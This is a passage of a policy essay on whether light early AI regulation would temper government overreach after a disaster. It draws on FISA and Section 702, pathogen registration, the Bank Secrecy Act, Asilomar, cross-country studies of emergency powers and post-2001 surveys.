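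The rules for laboratories and genetic engineers are closer to modest AI oversight than the wiretap and banking laws are, because they regulated people doing dangerous work, as AI oversight would. The wiretap law restrained the government, and the banking law made companies report on their customers.

### A court between the agencies and the wiretaps

Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 1978, after Senate investigators had exposed decades of warrantless spying on Americans. The Act created a secret court, and officials who wanted to wiretap someone inside the United States for foreign intelligence generally had to show its judges probable cause that the target was a foreign power or its agent. The Act also provided for emergencies, allowing agencies to wiretap without a warrant for fifteen days after a declaration of war.

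In 2001 these limits held for only a few weeks. The inspectors general of five federal agencies, including the CIA and the NSA, described what happened in their 2009 *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program*. The director of the CIA asked Michael Hayden, who ran the NSA, whether his agency could do more against terrorism. Hayden said it could not under existing law. When asked what he could do with more authority, he described what would be useful and technically feasible, and his description became the basis of a secret programme that President Bush authorised in October.

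The part of the program that the government later acknowledged let the NSA intercept international communications without a court order if it had a reasonable basis to think one party belonged to al-Qaeda or an affiliated group. Congress was amending FISA that same month through the PATRIOT Act, so the administration could have asked for this power openly.

John Yoo, a Justice Department lawyer, supplied the legal argument in November 2001, writing that FISA could not restrict the president's ability to conduct warrantless searches to protect national security. His memorandum did not mention the fifteen-day provision, even though that provision suggests Congress meant the Act to apply in wartime. No colleague in his office could point out the omission, because until 2003 he was the only lawyer there with access to the programme.

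The authorisation expired about every 45 days, a much shorter period than any sunset clause in the PATRIOT Act set. Before each renewal, intelligence staff wrote an assessment of the terrorist threat. Some of them called these the "scary memos", and they understood that the programme would probably continue if a memo identified a threat. The president kept renewing the authorisation for more than five years.

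FISA did eventually restrain the programme, but only partly. Yoo's successors, Jack Goldsmith and Patrick Philbin, noticed the wartime provision and found that his memoranda did not accurately describe some of what the NSA was doing. In March 2004 they told the White House that certain activities had to stop. The attorney general was in intensive care, and two White House officials went to his bedside to get his signature. He refused and said that his deputy, James Comey, was in charge. The president then renewed the programme without the Justice Department's approval, asserting in the renewal document that his constitutional powers displaced FISA.

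Comey, Goldsmith and FBI director Robert Mueller drafted resignation letters. Mueller cited "the plain language of the FISA statute". Within a week the president had changed some activities and ended others.

This is the best evidence for a softening effect in any of the four cases. Officials could point to a law Congress had passed in calmer times, and some surveillance stopped because of it. But that happened only after two and a half years, a change of staff and a threat of mass resignation. The main wiretapping programme survived. Goldsmith and Philbin found a new legal basis for it, arguing that Congress had exempted it from FISA by authorising military force after the attacks.

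### From secret programme to Section 702

The New York Times revealed the wiretapping in December 2005. The government then brought it under FISA court orders, and the last presidential authorisation expired in February 2007. Congress passed a temporary law that August and a longer-lasting one, which included Section 702, in July 2008.

Section 702 kept the court but changed what it reviewed. Under the 1978 rules, a judge considers each target. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that under Section 702, the court approved general procedures for up to a year at a time, and the government then chose its own targets. They had to be foreigners whom officials reasonably believed to be abroad, but they did not need any connection to terrorism. Their emails and calls are often with Americans, and agencies can search the collected material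 for those Americans without a warrant.

The inspectors general concluded that the 2008 law gave the government "even broader authority" to intercept international communications than the acknowledged part of the secret programme had. The American Civil Liberties Union went further in *Wiretap Report Questions Effectiveness Of Illegal NSA Spying*, saying that Congress had "effectively legalized" the whole unlawful programme. The Justice Department's inspector general thought the government should have moved the programme under the court sooner, because it had become less a temporary response and more "a permanent surveillance tool".

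The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), which had found little value in the telephone records, judged Section 702 more favourably in July 2014. It traced the law back to the authorisation of October 2001 and found that the law imposed "significantly fewer limits" than traditional FISA on the surveillance of foreigners abroad. But it saw no sign of deliberate abuse. According to the board, the programme had also helped to uncover and disrupt specific terrorist plots, so some of the loss of liberty under Section 702 improved security.

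FISA probably made the eventual system more regulated than it would have been otherwise. Before 1978, presidents of both parties had claimed the power to wiretap for national security without a warrant. Without the Act, President Bush would probably have claimed the same power, and Mueller would have had no statute to cite. There would also have been no court to take over the programme in 2007.

Whether FISA reduced the amount of surveillance is much less clear. Intelligence officials told the inspectors general that the court process was too slow for the threat they faced, and they bypassed it. Without the statute, the White House might have had less reason for secrecy, and Congress might have debated the programme in 2001 instead of 2006. An advocate can reasonably argue that FISA softened the response, but it did so late and mostly by changing how officials had to justify their surveillance.

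### What happened when Section 702 expired

Congress has renewed Section 702 several times, most recently in April 2024, for two years. By then agencies were using it for much more than counterterrorism. Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Divided Over Renewal of U.S. Surveillance Program as Deadline Nears* (2026) quotes the Electronic Privacy Information Center's complaint that a temporary counterterrorism power had spread to narcotics and cybersecurity. The government had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to the anoni.net community's article *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

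The same article reports that the FBI's searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. The drop suggests that the internal approval rules Congress wrote into the 2024 renewal worked well, though the count may be too low. *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, an opinion article in Homeland Security Newswire, describes press reports that an unpublished FISA court ruling criticised agencies for using filtering tools to pull up Americans' messages without recording this as a search.

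The 2024 renewal was due to expire on 20 April 2026. House Republicans tried and failed that week to pass a five-year extension, so Congress extended the deadline by ten days, as Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline* (2026) reported. The main dispute was whether officials should need a warrant to search for Americans' communications. Conservative Republicans demanded one, and some Democrats who had supported the programme no longer trusted the administration to run it, according to CNN's guide *FISA* (Grayer, 2026). On 29 April the House voted 235 to 191 to renew the programme until April 2029, but the Senate had not accepted the renewal, and a second short extension moved the deadline to 12 June.

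Negotiations then collapsed over an appointment that had little to do with the law. President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official with no background in national security, as temporary head of the intelligence agencies. Democrats had already objected to Pulte's pursuit of the president's political opponents over alleged mortgage fraud, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring*. On 5 June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the House bill, Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reported. Section 702 lapsed a week later. Congress had missed the deadline for the first time in nearly two decades, according to Shutt's *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves*.

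Collection continued because the court had approved another year of surveillance in March, and the law keeps such approvals in force until they expire, in this case on 17 March 2027. In November the new director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected. He still wanted a renewal soon, in case internet companies began refusing to cooperate.

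If Congress does nothing before March, the government will generally have to return to the 1978 procedure of getting a court order for each target. The Congressional Research Service reports that in early June the Republican chairs of the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees asked the administration to prepare an executive order, "if necessary", to authorise surveillance that the lapse would otherwise prevent. President Bush did much the same in October 2001, when FISA did not allow the surveillance he wanted, but this time the suggestion came from Congress and did not follow an attack.

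The Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, but the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees want to renew the law before the new Congress meets (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). One of them, Jim Himes, has warned that a renewal next year would produce "a very different 702". Some legislators want to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which would avoid a separate vote on warrants. Negotiators had not settled the question by 18 November.

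The lapse is a partial exception to the pattern of routine renewal. Congress let a major surveillance power expire during a fragile ceasefire with Iran, while officials warned of a heightened threat. It did so because legislators distrusted the people who would use the power, and probably also because they knew the lapse would have no effect for nine months.

### Registering the people who handle pathogens

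In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with links to white supremacists, ordered three vials of plague bacteria by post. Owning them was legal, so prosecutors charged him with fraud over how he had obtained them. The following year, Congress told health officials to list the most dangerous pathogens and toxins and regulate their transfer, as part of an antiterrorism law passed after the Oklahoma City bombing. From 1997, laboratories had to register before sending or receiving anything on the list.

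The rules covered movement and not possession. A laboratory that already held anthrax and never shipped any had no duty to tell anyone.

In autumn 2001, the anthrax letters killed five people and sickened seventeen others. Investigators needed to know which laboratories held the bacterium, but the government had no complete list. Congress responded first with the PATRIOT Act, which barred certain groups from handling listed pathogens. These groups included people with serious criminal convictions and most citizens of countries that the United States regarded as sponsors of terrorism. A June 2002 law then required laboratories to register the listed pathogens they held and required checks on everyone with access. The FBI took fingerprints and compared names with criminal, immigration and terrorism records.

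The 2002 law used the earlier rule as a template. It extended the existing list and registration system from transfers to possession, and from laboratories to individual scientists. Critics of AI oversight can cite this as a very clear example of a modest duty on institutions turning into checks on people.

This case also gives the advocates some support, because the new burden fell on thousands of researchers who had chosen to work with dangerous organisms and hardly at all on the public. Winter and Bullock expect this kind of narrow response from a government that already knows the field. A government that had never regulated laboratories might have banned all private work on anthrax, or taken years to decide what to control.

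A simpler explanation, though, is that few people have any reason to keep anthrax, so almost any rule about possessing it would have fallen on laboratories. Officials could also have taken a list of dangerous organisms from existing export controls on biological weapons. The 1996 rules may have saved Congress some months of work without changing whom the new law affected. They did not moderate the general response to terrorism, since Congress was expanding surveillance of the wider population in the same weeks.

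The narrow response still did some harm. Iowa State University destroyed its anthrax collection in October 2001 to avoid the cost and risk of guarding it. In 2003 Thomas Butler, a plague researcher in Texas, reported that thirty vials were missing, and dozens of FBI agents came to his university. A jury acquitted him of most of the plague charges but convicted him of others, mainly over research contracts, and he went to prison.

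In 2008 the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the army's biodefence laboratory, had sent the letters. He had killed himself before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Academy of Sciences panel later said that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the 1996 rules could not have prevented the attack, because Ivins already worked with anthrax and did not need to order any. The attack also led to a second round of new controls, about a decade after the first, which required laboratories with the most dangerous agents to keep assessing whether their staff were reliable.

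This suggests that a gap in the first rule can determine what the second one covers. Legislators had regulated transfers, but the attacker probably hadn't needed one, so possession was the obvious next thing to regulate. An AI law that covered only the largest developers would have a similar gap if a catastrophe came from an altered open-weight model running on someone's own hardware. The natural extension would be to register the hardware or its users.

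### Banks as informants

Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970 out of concern about tax evaders and criminals who used foreign bank accounts. It let the Treasury require banks to keep records and report large cash transactions, and the Treasury set the reporting threshold at $10,000. The Act was surveillance from the beginning, because banks report on their customers. It is therefore a better guide to customer checks at data centres than to published safety plans.

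The Supreme Court upheld the reporting rules in 1974. Justice Lewis Powell concurred but warned that extending them significantly would raise difficult constitutional questions. Inflation then extended them to smaller transactions in real terms, without any vote. The threshold stayed at $10,000 for more than half a century, although $10,000 in 1972 had the purchasing power of over $70,000 today.

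Much of the system's growth came before 2001, and most of it had to do with drugs. Many banks ignored the rules until 1985, when the Bank of Boston pleaded guilty to failing to report more than $1 billion in cash shipments. In 1986 Congress made it a crime to launder money or to split up a transaction to stay below the reporting threshold. In 1992 it authorised the Treasury to make banks report transactions they found suspicious, and forbade the banks to tell the customer. Banks filed about 81,000 of these suspicious activity reports in 1997 and about 163,000 in 2000.

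Public opposition had been the one serious obstacle to this growth. In December 1998 bank regulators proposed "know your customer" rules, which would have required banks to determine where each customer's money came from and watch for unusual activity. More than 200,000 people sent comments, nearly all of them hostile, and the regulators withdrew the proposal in March 1999.

After the September 2001 attacks, the PATRIOT Act required banks to verify their customers' identities. This requirement was narrower than the 1998 proposal. In 2016, the Treasury added a duty to build a risk profile of each customer, which was much closer to that proposal. The Act also led to reporting duties for more kinds of business, such as stockbrokers, and let investigators send suspects' names to thousands of financial institutions and ask for matches.

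Suspicious activity reports from banks grew no faster after the 2001 attacks than before them. The number of reports rose by about 26 per cent a year from 1997 to 2000, and by roughly 23 per cent a year from 2001 to 2006, when it went from about 204,000 to about 567,000. The clearest effects of the attacks were to extend reporting to other industries and to revive an identity check that the public had helped defeat two years earlier.

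In the 2023 fiscal year, the Treasury received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports from all industries and about 20.8 million reports of large cash transactions. Officials can lower the threshold for reporting cash transactions without a disaster or a new law. In March 2025 the Treasury cut it to $200 for cheque cashers, money transmitters and similar businesses in parts of California and Texas near the Mexican border, then raised it to $1,000 later that year.

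This case is the critics' best evidence for the growth effect, because so much of the expansion came before the attacks. An advocate could attribute the growth to the war on drugs, which would have produced some form of financial surveillance anyway. That is probably true of the laundering laws, but inflation widened the surveillance only because the rules already had a fixed threshold. AI laws also have fixed thresholds. As computing gets cheaper, a threshold set as an amount of computation will cover more people unless somebody raises it.

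There is little sign that the existing rules softened the response. The best argument that they did is that Congress, which already had a reporting system, worked through the banks instead of giving agencies direct access to every account. But soon after the attacks, the Treasury also began secretly demanding records from SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries messages about international payments. Newspapers revealed this in 2006. As with FISA, officials were not satisfied with the existing system and secretly created another way to get information.

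Reporting under the old rules had also failed to reveal the plot. The staff of the 9/11 Commission found that no bank had reported the hijackers as suspicious before the attacks, and that none had much reason to, because their transactions looked ordinary. The government responded to the attacks by collecting more reports.

### Genetic engineers who regulated themselves

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different species. Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, planned to give a human gut bacterium genes from a monkey virus that caused tumours in animals. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacterium escaped, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and other leading researchers publicly asked scientists everywhere to suspend the riskiest kinds of work.

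About 140 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 and agreed to resume most experiments under precautions that matched the estimated danger. These included physical precautions, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, and biological ones, such as weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments remained off limits.

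The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these ideas into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment and required local committees to review experiments. They applied only to institutions that took federal money, and an institution that broke them could lose that money. Private companies complied voluntarily.

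The NIH then relaxed the rules in stages from the end of 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt or needed only basic precautions. Experience had suggested that the original fears were exaggerated, and the laboratory strain of the bacterium turned out to be very hard to make dangerous. This is the reverse of what happened with the Bank Secrecy Act, and it shows that light rules don't always lead to heavier ones.

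Several things made the guidelines easier to relax. An agency could revise them without going through Congress. The people under the rules were respected experts who wanted them loosened, and they had evidence that the risk was low. No group comparable to drug investigators depended on the restrictions. AI developers share the first two advantages to some extent, but the evidence may not favor them, because new AI models keep gaining dangerous capabilities, whereas biologists learned that their bacteria were safer than they had feared.

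Many scientists also credit Asilomar with preventing legislation. Berg later argued that the meeting earned the public's trust and so helped researchers avoid restrictive laws. This fits Maxwell and his co-authors' theory that voluntary restraint leaves the public too little to gain from campaigning for a law.

This is doubtful because the strongest push for legislation came after the guidelines. In the summer of 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the research at Harvard and MIT for several months, and in 1977 it passed its own ordinance. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills that year. Several would have turned the NIH guidelines into law and extended them to private companies, so voluntary restraint had become a model for legislation before any disaster occurred.

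None of the bills passed. Scientists lobbied hard against them, and new evidence emerged during the debate in Congress that the laboratory bacteria were weak. Senator Edward Kennedy, who sponsored the strictest major bill, withdrew his support for it that autumn. The guidelines may also have helped by giving legislators a reason to think the research was already being supervised. But James Watson, who co-discovered DNA's structure and signed the 1974 appeal, came to regret the effort because he believed scientists had frightened the public about an imaginary danger. If he was right, Asilomar helped create the threat of legislation in the first place.

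Susan Wright argues in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that the organisers of the Asilomar meeting kept the discussion to laboratory accidents, which scientists could claim to manage, and left out biological weapons and the wider social effects of genetic engineering. She also attributes much of the later relaxation of the rules to political and commercial pressure, including fear of losing ground to foreign competitors. Benjamin Hurlbut, who studies the relationship between science and democracy, criticises the way people remember the meeting. He argues that it has become a founding story for the belief that scientists should decide which risks deserve attention and that the law should follow their judgement.

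These criticisms change what the case suggests about AI. In Berg's account, responsible experts adopted modest rules and loosened them when the evidence allowed. In Wright's account, an industry and its scientific allies chose which questions to consider, then removed rules that had become inconvenient. A civil libertarian might be content with either account, since surveillance did not increase. But someone who cares about the prevention effect has reason to worry about Wright's, because rules that a regulated group can remove so easily may not prevent much.

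The case can't show whether existing rules soften the response to a disaster, because no genetically engineered organism escaped and caused an epidemic. If one had in 1978, Congress might have turned the guidelines into a system of licences and background checks, as it later did with the pathogen rules.

### The four cases together

| Case | Rule beforehand | Shock | What followed | Role of the earlier rule |
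|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISA | A court order for each target | Attacks of September 2001 | A secret bypass, partly cut back in 2004; Section 702 from 2008, which lapsed in June 2026 while collection continued | Ignored, then a partial restraint, then a template |
| Pathogens | Registration for transfers | Anthrax letters, 2001 | Registration of possession and FBI checks on individuals | Template |
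| Bank Secrecy Act | Reports of large cash and suspicious transactions | Attacks of September 2001 | Identity checks, more industries, secret access to payment records | Template, after decades of growth without a disaster |
| Recombinant DNA | NIH guidelines for funded laboratories | None | Failed bills in Congress, then relaxation | Template for bills that failed; no test of softening |

None of these cases has a control, such as a similar country that suffered a similar attack without an earlier rule. The three disasters give some evidence about H₁, the loss of liberty when rules already exist, but H₀, the loss without them, never happened and has to be imagined. The government gained new powers after all three disasters, so an earlier rule does not guarantee a mild response, but the cases can't show whether the government would have gained more without the rule. Three of the cases also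 concern a single autumn in one country, so they are weak evidence of how often each outcome occurs.

These cases suggest that the content of the first rule matters. FISA limited what officials could do, and some of them eventually used it to refuse an order. The pathogen and banking rules required other people to register or report, and after the attacks the government extended those rules to more people. Most proposals for modest AI oversight resemble the pathogen and banking rules because they put duties on developers and none on the state. Advocates who hope early oversight will soften the response to a disaster would have better grounds for that hope if the law also limited what the government could do afterward.

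## Cross-country studies of emergencies and government power

Economists and political scientists have studied how often disasters enlarge government by comparing dozens of countries at a time, including some where a crisis changed little. None of their studies concerns an AI disaster, and most don't measure surveillance. Many count states of emergency, formal declarations that usually shift power to the executive and let it restrict people's rights.

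Emergency declarations are easy to count because governments have to announce them, but the count can mislead about how much power governments use. A government may lock down the whole country under ordinary public health law without declaring an emergency, or declare one and barely use the powers it gives.

### Emergencies after terrorism and natural disasters

The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt have done much of this work. In *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?* (2020), they compared 79 countries with Western-style constitutions. More terrorist incidents made a state of emergency more likely, and repression generally rose substantially after a government declared one. Governments declared fewer emergencies in election years, supposedly because they expected voters to disapprove. Countries already under a state of emergency were also more likely to suffer further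 attacks.

These results support the advocates' premise that frightened governments take new powers and use them. But governments tend to declare emergencies when they expect more violence, so a worsening threat could explain the declaration, the repression and the later attacks, and some of the repression might have happened without a declaration.

Terrorism is also an awkward test because repression can provoke attacks. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022), in *Emergencies*, therefore studied natural disasters, which repression can't provoke, using data on up to 122 countries from 1990 to 2011. They scored each constitution on how easily the executive can declare an emergency and how much power the executive then gains, for instance to dissolve parliament, suspend rights, seize property or censor the press. They compared these scores with the number of people disasters killed in each country, adjusting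 for the number affected and for differences such as income and type of government.

More people died in disasters where emergency provisions gave the executive more power, although such provisions are meant to protect people. Bjørnskov and Voigt think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to increase their power. Basic human rights also suffered more where an emergency was easier to declare. But emergency powers may not explain the deaths, because countries where those powers are sweeping may also have worse hospitals and less safe buildings, which would raise the death toll whatever the government did.

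Governments don't always follow the rules for declaring an emergency. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, judged 115 of 853 declarations unlawful. Autocracies broke their constitutions more often than democracies did. Unlawful declarations were also more likely where a second chamber of parliament had to approve the emergency, perhaps because some governments found this step inconvenient and skipped it.

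The pattern for democracies reversed during the pandemic. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026) found in *Covid and the Constitution* that democracies were substantially more likely than other countries to have unlawful emergencies, and that a better rule of law raised the risk. A government in a hurry can break exacting laws more easily than an autocrat can break the few limits he has, so this doesn't mean that democracies treated people more harshly. The Bush administration did something similar in 2001, when it found that FISA did not allow the wiretapping it wanted.

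### Whether legal limits soften the response

Statistical studies give mixed evidence that legal limits on the state hold after a disaster.

The most discouraging result comes from *Is constitutionalized media freedom only window dressing?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2020), which tested whether constitutional protections reduce the loss of press freedom that often follows terrorist attacks. It found no such effect, either from clauses that explicitly protect the media or from indirect protections such as guarantees of judicial independence. This is close to a direct test of the softening effect, because the rules existed before the attack and limited what the government could do after it. But a constitutional clause can be very general. A statute that forbids one specific practice and gives a court or regulator the power to stop it might work better, as Norway's data protection law did during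 the pandemic.

Bjørnskov and Voigt (2025), in *Much Ado about Nothing?*, reached a similar conclusion about counterterrorism laws. They combined a database of almost 2,000 such laws with records of terrorist attacks by domestic groups from 1970 to 2014. A country's emergency provisions did not affect how likely it was to pass new counterterrorism laws. The number of attacks, rather than the new laws, explained the deterioration in civil liberties.

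If attacks reduce liberty regardless of the laws already in place, H₁ will be close to H₀, the softening effect will be small, and the advocates will have to rely almost entirely on the prevention effect. The 2025 study can't show whether this is true, because its database records only new laws, not how much counterterrorism law a country already had. The advocates need a comparison between countries that had extensive counterterrorism law before an attack and countries that had none.

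Other results suggest that the content of the law does matter. *Terrorism and Emergency Constitutions in the Muslim World* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2022) finds that governments declared emergencies more often when their constitutions made this politically easy. They also tended to increase repression more after terrorist attacks when the constitution gave them more discretion. It is striking that constitutional text made any difference, since most of these governments were autocratic.

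One way to reconcile these findings is that governments use the powers a constitution gives them more reliably than they respect the rights it promises. That would be a reason to keep emergency powers over AI narrow rather than rely on a general statement about privacy to restrain broad ones. Giving the legislature a larger role would not be enough. In *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2018), large natural disasters were more likely to lead to a state of emergency when the constitution gave more power to the legislature.

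Research on the pandemic is somewhat more encouraging. The literature review *COVID-19 and democracy* describes work by Lewkowicz and colleagues, who found that countries with a stronger rule of law and more electoral democracy had a lower risk of democratic decline. It also cites evidence that strengthening democratic accountability beforehand reduced the risk. But these countries had many other advantages, and neither result isolates the effect of a particular rule.

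### Preparedness and COVID-19

The closest test of whether readiness reduces the use of emergency powers comes from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Emergency Powers in Response to COVID-19*, Lundgren, Klamberg and colleagues (2020) studied 180 states from 1 January to 12 June 2020 and counted 101 that declared a state of emergency. They expected better-prepared states to be less likely to declare one, because those states could control the disease by other means.

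They measured preparedness with the Global Health Security Index, which rates a country's ability to prevent and mitigate pandemics. They estimated how the probability of an emergency varied with preparedness, the strength of democracy and the number of emergencies in the same region. They adjusted for income, COVID-19 deaths, population age, past emergencies and how strict each government's measures already were.

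Better-prepared states were less likely to declare an emergency, but the result was not statistically significant at the 95 per cent level. If preparedness made no difference, chance alone would produce a relationship at least this strong more than one time in twenty. The paper plots the relationship, but its text doesn't give the size of the effect. Lundgren and his co-authors say their hypothesis received "only weak support" and remained uncertain. A real but modest benefit could easily produce this result in a sample of 180 states, so the result isn't evidence that preparedness has no effect.

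Their conclusion is less cautious, stating that preparedness shaped governments' decisions and that weak democracies with poor preparedness were considerably more likely to declare emergencies. When the article was published in a journal, a University of Gothenburg news release also presented preparedness as one of three main patterns, without noting the uncertainty. Advocates who cite the study should use the more cautious wording of its results.

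The strongest finding was that weak democracies declared emergencies more often than robust democracies or autocracies. Lundgren and his co-authors argue that an autocrat already has the powers an emergency would provide, while voters in a robust democracy deter leaders from declaring one. A state was also more likely to declare an emergency when many of its neighbours had done so. The number of deaths in a country made no significant difference, and fifty states declared an emergency before anyone there had died of the disease. After an AI disaster, governments might likewise follow their neighbours, even if the disaster had not affected their own countries.

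Even a strong result for preparedness would only partly support the advocates' case. The index mostly reflects what a state can do, so it is closer to the expert government that Winter and Bullock want than to safety plans written by companies. Lundgren and his co-authors also suggest that a prepared state might avoid declaring an emergency by using a track-and-trace system, but that would replace emergency powers with surveillance, which is also a loss of liberty. A government that could trace every user of a dangerous AI model might never need to declare an emergency, but a civil libertarian would hardly call that a softer response.

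### Why prepared countries are hard to compare

Even a clear difference between prepared and unprepared countries might have nothing to do with preparation. Suppose there are 100 rich and 100 poor countries, and preparation has no effect. After a disaster, 30 per cent of the rich countries and 70 per cent of the poor ones declare an emergency. If most of the prepared countries are rich, prepared countries will still declare emergencies less often than unprepared ones.

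| | Prepared | Unprepared |
|---|---|---|
| Rich countries | 80, with 24 emergencies | 20, with 6 emergencies |
| Poor countries | 20, with 14 emergencies | 80, with 56 emergencies |
| All countries | 100, with 38 emergencies | 100, with 62 emergencies |

In this invented example, prepared countries declare far fewer emergencies even though preparation had no effect. Researchers can correct for income, as Lundgren and his co-authors did, by comparing countries with similar incomes. They can't correct for differences that nobody has measured well, such as how competent officials are or how much the public trusts them.

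Comparisons between countries can also understate the benefits of preparation. Countries may prepare because they face greater danger, perhaps after an earlier epidemic, and would then declare more emergencies than safer countries despite being better prepared. Adjusting for too many factors can also hide a real benefit. If preparation helps by letting a government avoid strict measures, comparing only countries with equally strict measures removes part of that benefit from the estimate.

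The same difficulty would arise with AI. If the European Union reacted more mildly than the United States to an AI disaster, its AI Act might be the reason, but its privacy laws and courts might explain the difference better.

Comparing the same countries at different times avoids some of these problems, because a country's institutions change little in a year. International IDEA's *Pandemic states of emergency* reports that more countries declared emergencies in the first wave than in any later wave, including much larger ones. Governments may have learned to manage with fewer special powers, which would support the case for preparation. But some had probably put the powers they needed into ordinary law by then, as France did after its terrorist attacks. Vaccines and public impatience may also have made declarations less common.

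### How many pandemic violations governments reversed

Early in the pandemic, the V-Dem Institute, which measures democracy around the world, warned in *Pandemic Backsliding* that 48 countries faced a high risk of democratic decline. It then tracked how 144 governments used their emergency measures.

*Pandemic Backsliding* (Kolvani, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2021) covers March 2020 to June 2021. Its index runs from 0 to 1 and combines seven kinds of violation: discrimination, breaches of rights that governments may never suspend, measures without a time limit, restrictions on the legislature, restrictions on the media, abusive enforcement and official disinformation. The average score fell from 0.24 in the second quarter of 2020 to 0.18 a year later.

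| Violations | Countries, second quarter of 2020 | Countries, second quarter of 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 34 |
| Minor | 31 | 49 |
| Moderate | 59 | 42 |
| Major | 37 | 19 |

Forty-four countries reached the major category at some point in the period, and 19 were in it at the end, so 25 had moved to a lower one. Complete reversals were less common. Of the 131 governments that committed at least one violation, 21 (about one in six) had none in the final quarter.

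Some reversals came from courts. Lesotho's prime minister dissolved parliament in March 2020, but the High Court ruled the next month that this was illegal, and parliament returned. The country's score fell from 0.4 to 0.1. In El Salvador, judges ruled against President Nayib Bukele three times over arbitrary arrests and detentions, but he defied them and later orchestrated a purge of the judges involved.

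Kolvani and her co-authors concluded that the worst fears about the pandemic's effect on democracy had not come true, but noted that many countries still had measures with no time limit. Since the pandemic wasn't over in June 2021, the data can't show whether governments kept powers after the danger had passed. The data may also miss some abuses, because Edgell, Lachapelle and colleagues told coders, in the online notes to *Pandemic Backsliding*, to choose the less severe rating when in doubt.

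The index has no category for surveillance, which is a larger gap for the liberty argument. A government could track every phone in the country under a lawful measure with an end date and still score zero. Singapore's police could access contact-tracing data without necessarily breaking any of the seven standards. The figures are therefore good evidence that many abuses of emergency powers recede at least partly while a crisis continues, but they offer little evidence about what happens to the data governments collect.

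### Wars, financial crises and the size of government

Higgs's ratchet theory predicts that government stays larger after a crisis. Economists have tested this over longer periods by measuring both the size of government, such as its spending, and its scope, the range of activities it undertakes or regulates.

Young and Bologna (2016), in *Crises and Government*, studied 70 countries between 1966 and 2010. They used a standard list of financial crises compiled by Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, and estimated how government changed five and ten years after each one. Most of the effects were statistically insignificant. Inflation and currency crises reduced regulation over ten years, and this result was reasonably robust. Countries that spent more of the period from 1970 to 2010 in crisis also had weaker legal systems and property rights, though weak legal systems may well cause crises.

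Other versions of the same research gave different results. A 2014 working paper, also titled *Crises and Government* (Bologna and Young 2014), reported that government shrank after banking crises and grew after foreign debt crises. A book chapter with the same title reported that currency crises enlarged government over five years, and by more over ten. The results vary too much between versions to support a general ratchet or rule one out.

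Wars seem to have a more lasting effect. O'Reilly and Powell (2015), in *War and the growth of government*, examined all wars from 1965 to 2010 and found that war permanently expanded the scope of regulation but had no systematic effect on the size of government. This partly supports Higgs, who expected both to grow. The regulation result counts against the economist Mancur Olson, who had suggested that war might have the opposite effect by breaking up interest groups and making market reforms possible. The study's main weakness is that it averages over very different wars, in countries that were probably unlike their peaceful neighbours before the fighting began.

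The two sets of results may differ because they involve different kinds of shocks. A war gives officials reasons to control production, trade and movement, and those controls can outlast the fighting. A currency crisis often leaves a government short of money, so the government may remove regulations to try to revive the economy or satisfy lenders. An AI-assisted attack would be more like a war, because the government would be trying to stop an enemy. If the attack mainly froze the banks, as in Russell's example, the government might face pressure to impose some controls and remove others at the same time.

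Both studies are better suited to predicting what would happen to AI companies than to private people. Permanent licensing of developers would expand regulation in roughly the way O'Reilly and Powell measured. A secret programme like the NSA's collection of telephone records could continue for years without changing either measure, because it costs little compared with a national budget and places no visible new rule on most businesses.

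## Surveys and experiments on trading liberty for safety

Cross-country statistics can show that governments take new powers after a disaster, but not whether the public wanted them to. Supporters of the liberty argument usually assume that frightened people would accept or even demand intrusive surveillance. Pollsters have asked about this many times since 2001, mostly in the United States and mostly about terrorism.

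### Fear and trust after September 2001

The political scientists Darren Davis and Brian Silver surveyed 1,448 American adults by telephone between November 2001 and January 2002, after the anthrax letters had added to the fear of terrorism. On each of several issues, people chose between a position favouring security and one favouring civil liberties.

Michigan State University's *Americans Unwilling to Give Up Civil Liberties in Exchange for Enhanced Security* (2002) reports that 84 per cent of respondents were very or somewhat concerned about another attack, yet most still chose liberty on most issues. Some 66 per cent opposed government monitoring of telephone and email conversations, 77 per cent opposed searching suspected terrorists without a warrant, and 53 per cent opposed detaining suspects indefinitely. But 54 per cent supported a national identity card, and 60 per cent said schoolteachers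 should have no right to criticise anti-terrorism policy in class.

The NSA began its secret wiretapping in October 2001, when about two-thirds of Americans would probably have opposed monitoring of that general kind. This is evidence against the view that public demand produced the surveillance of that period.

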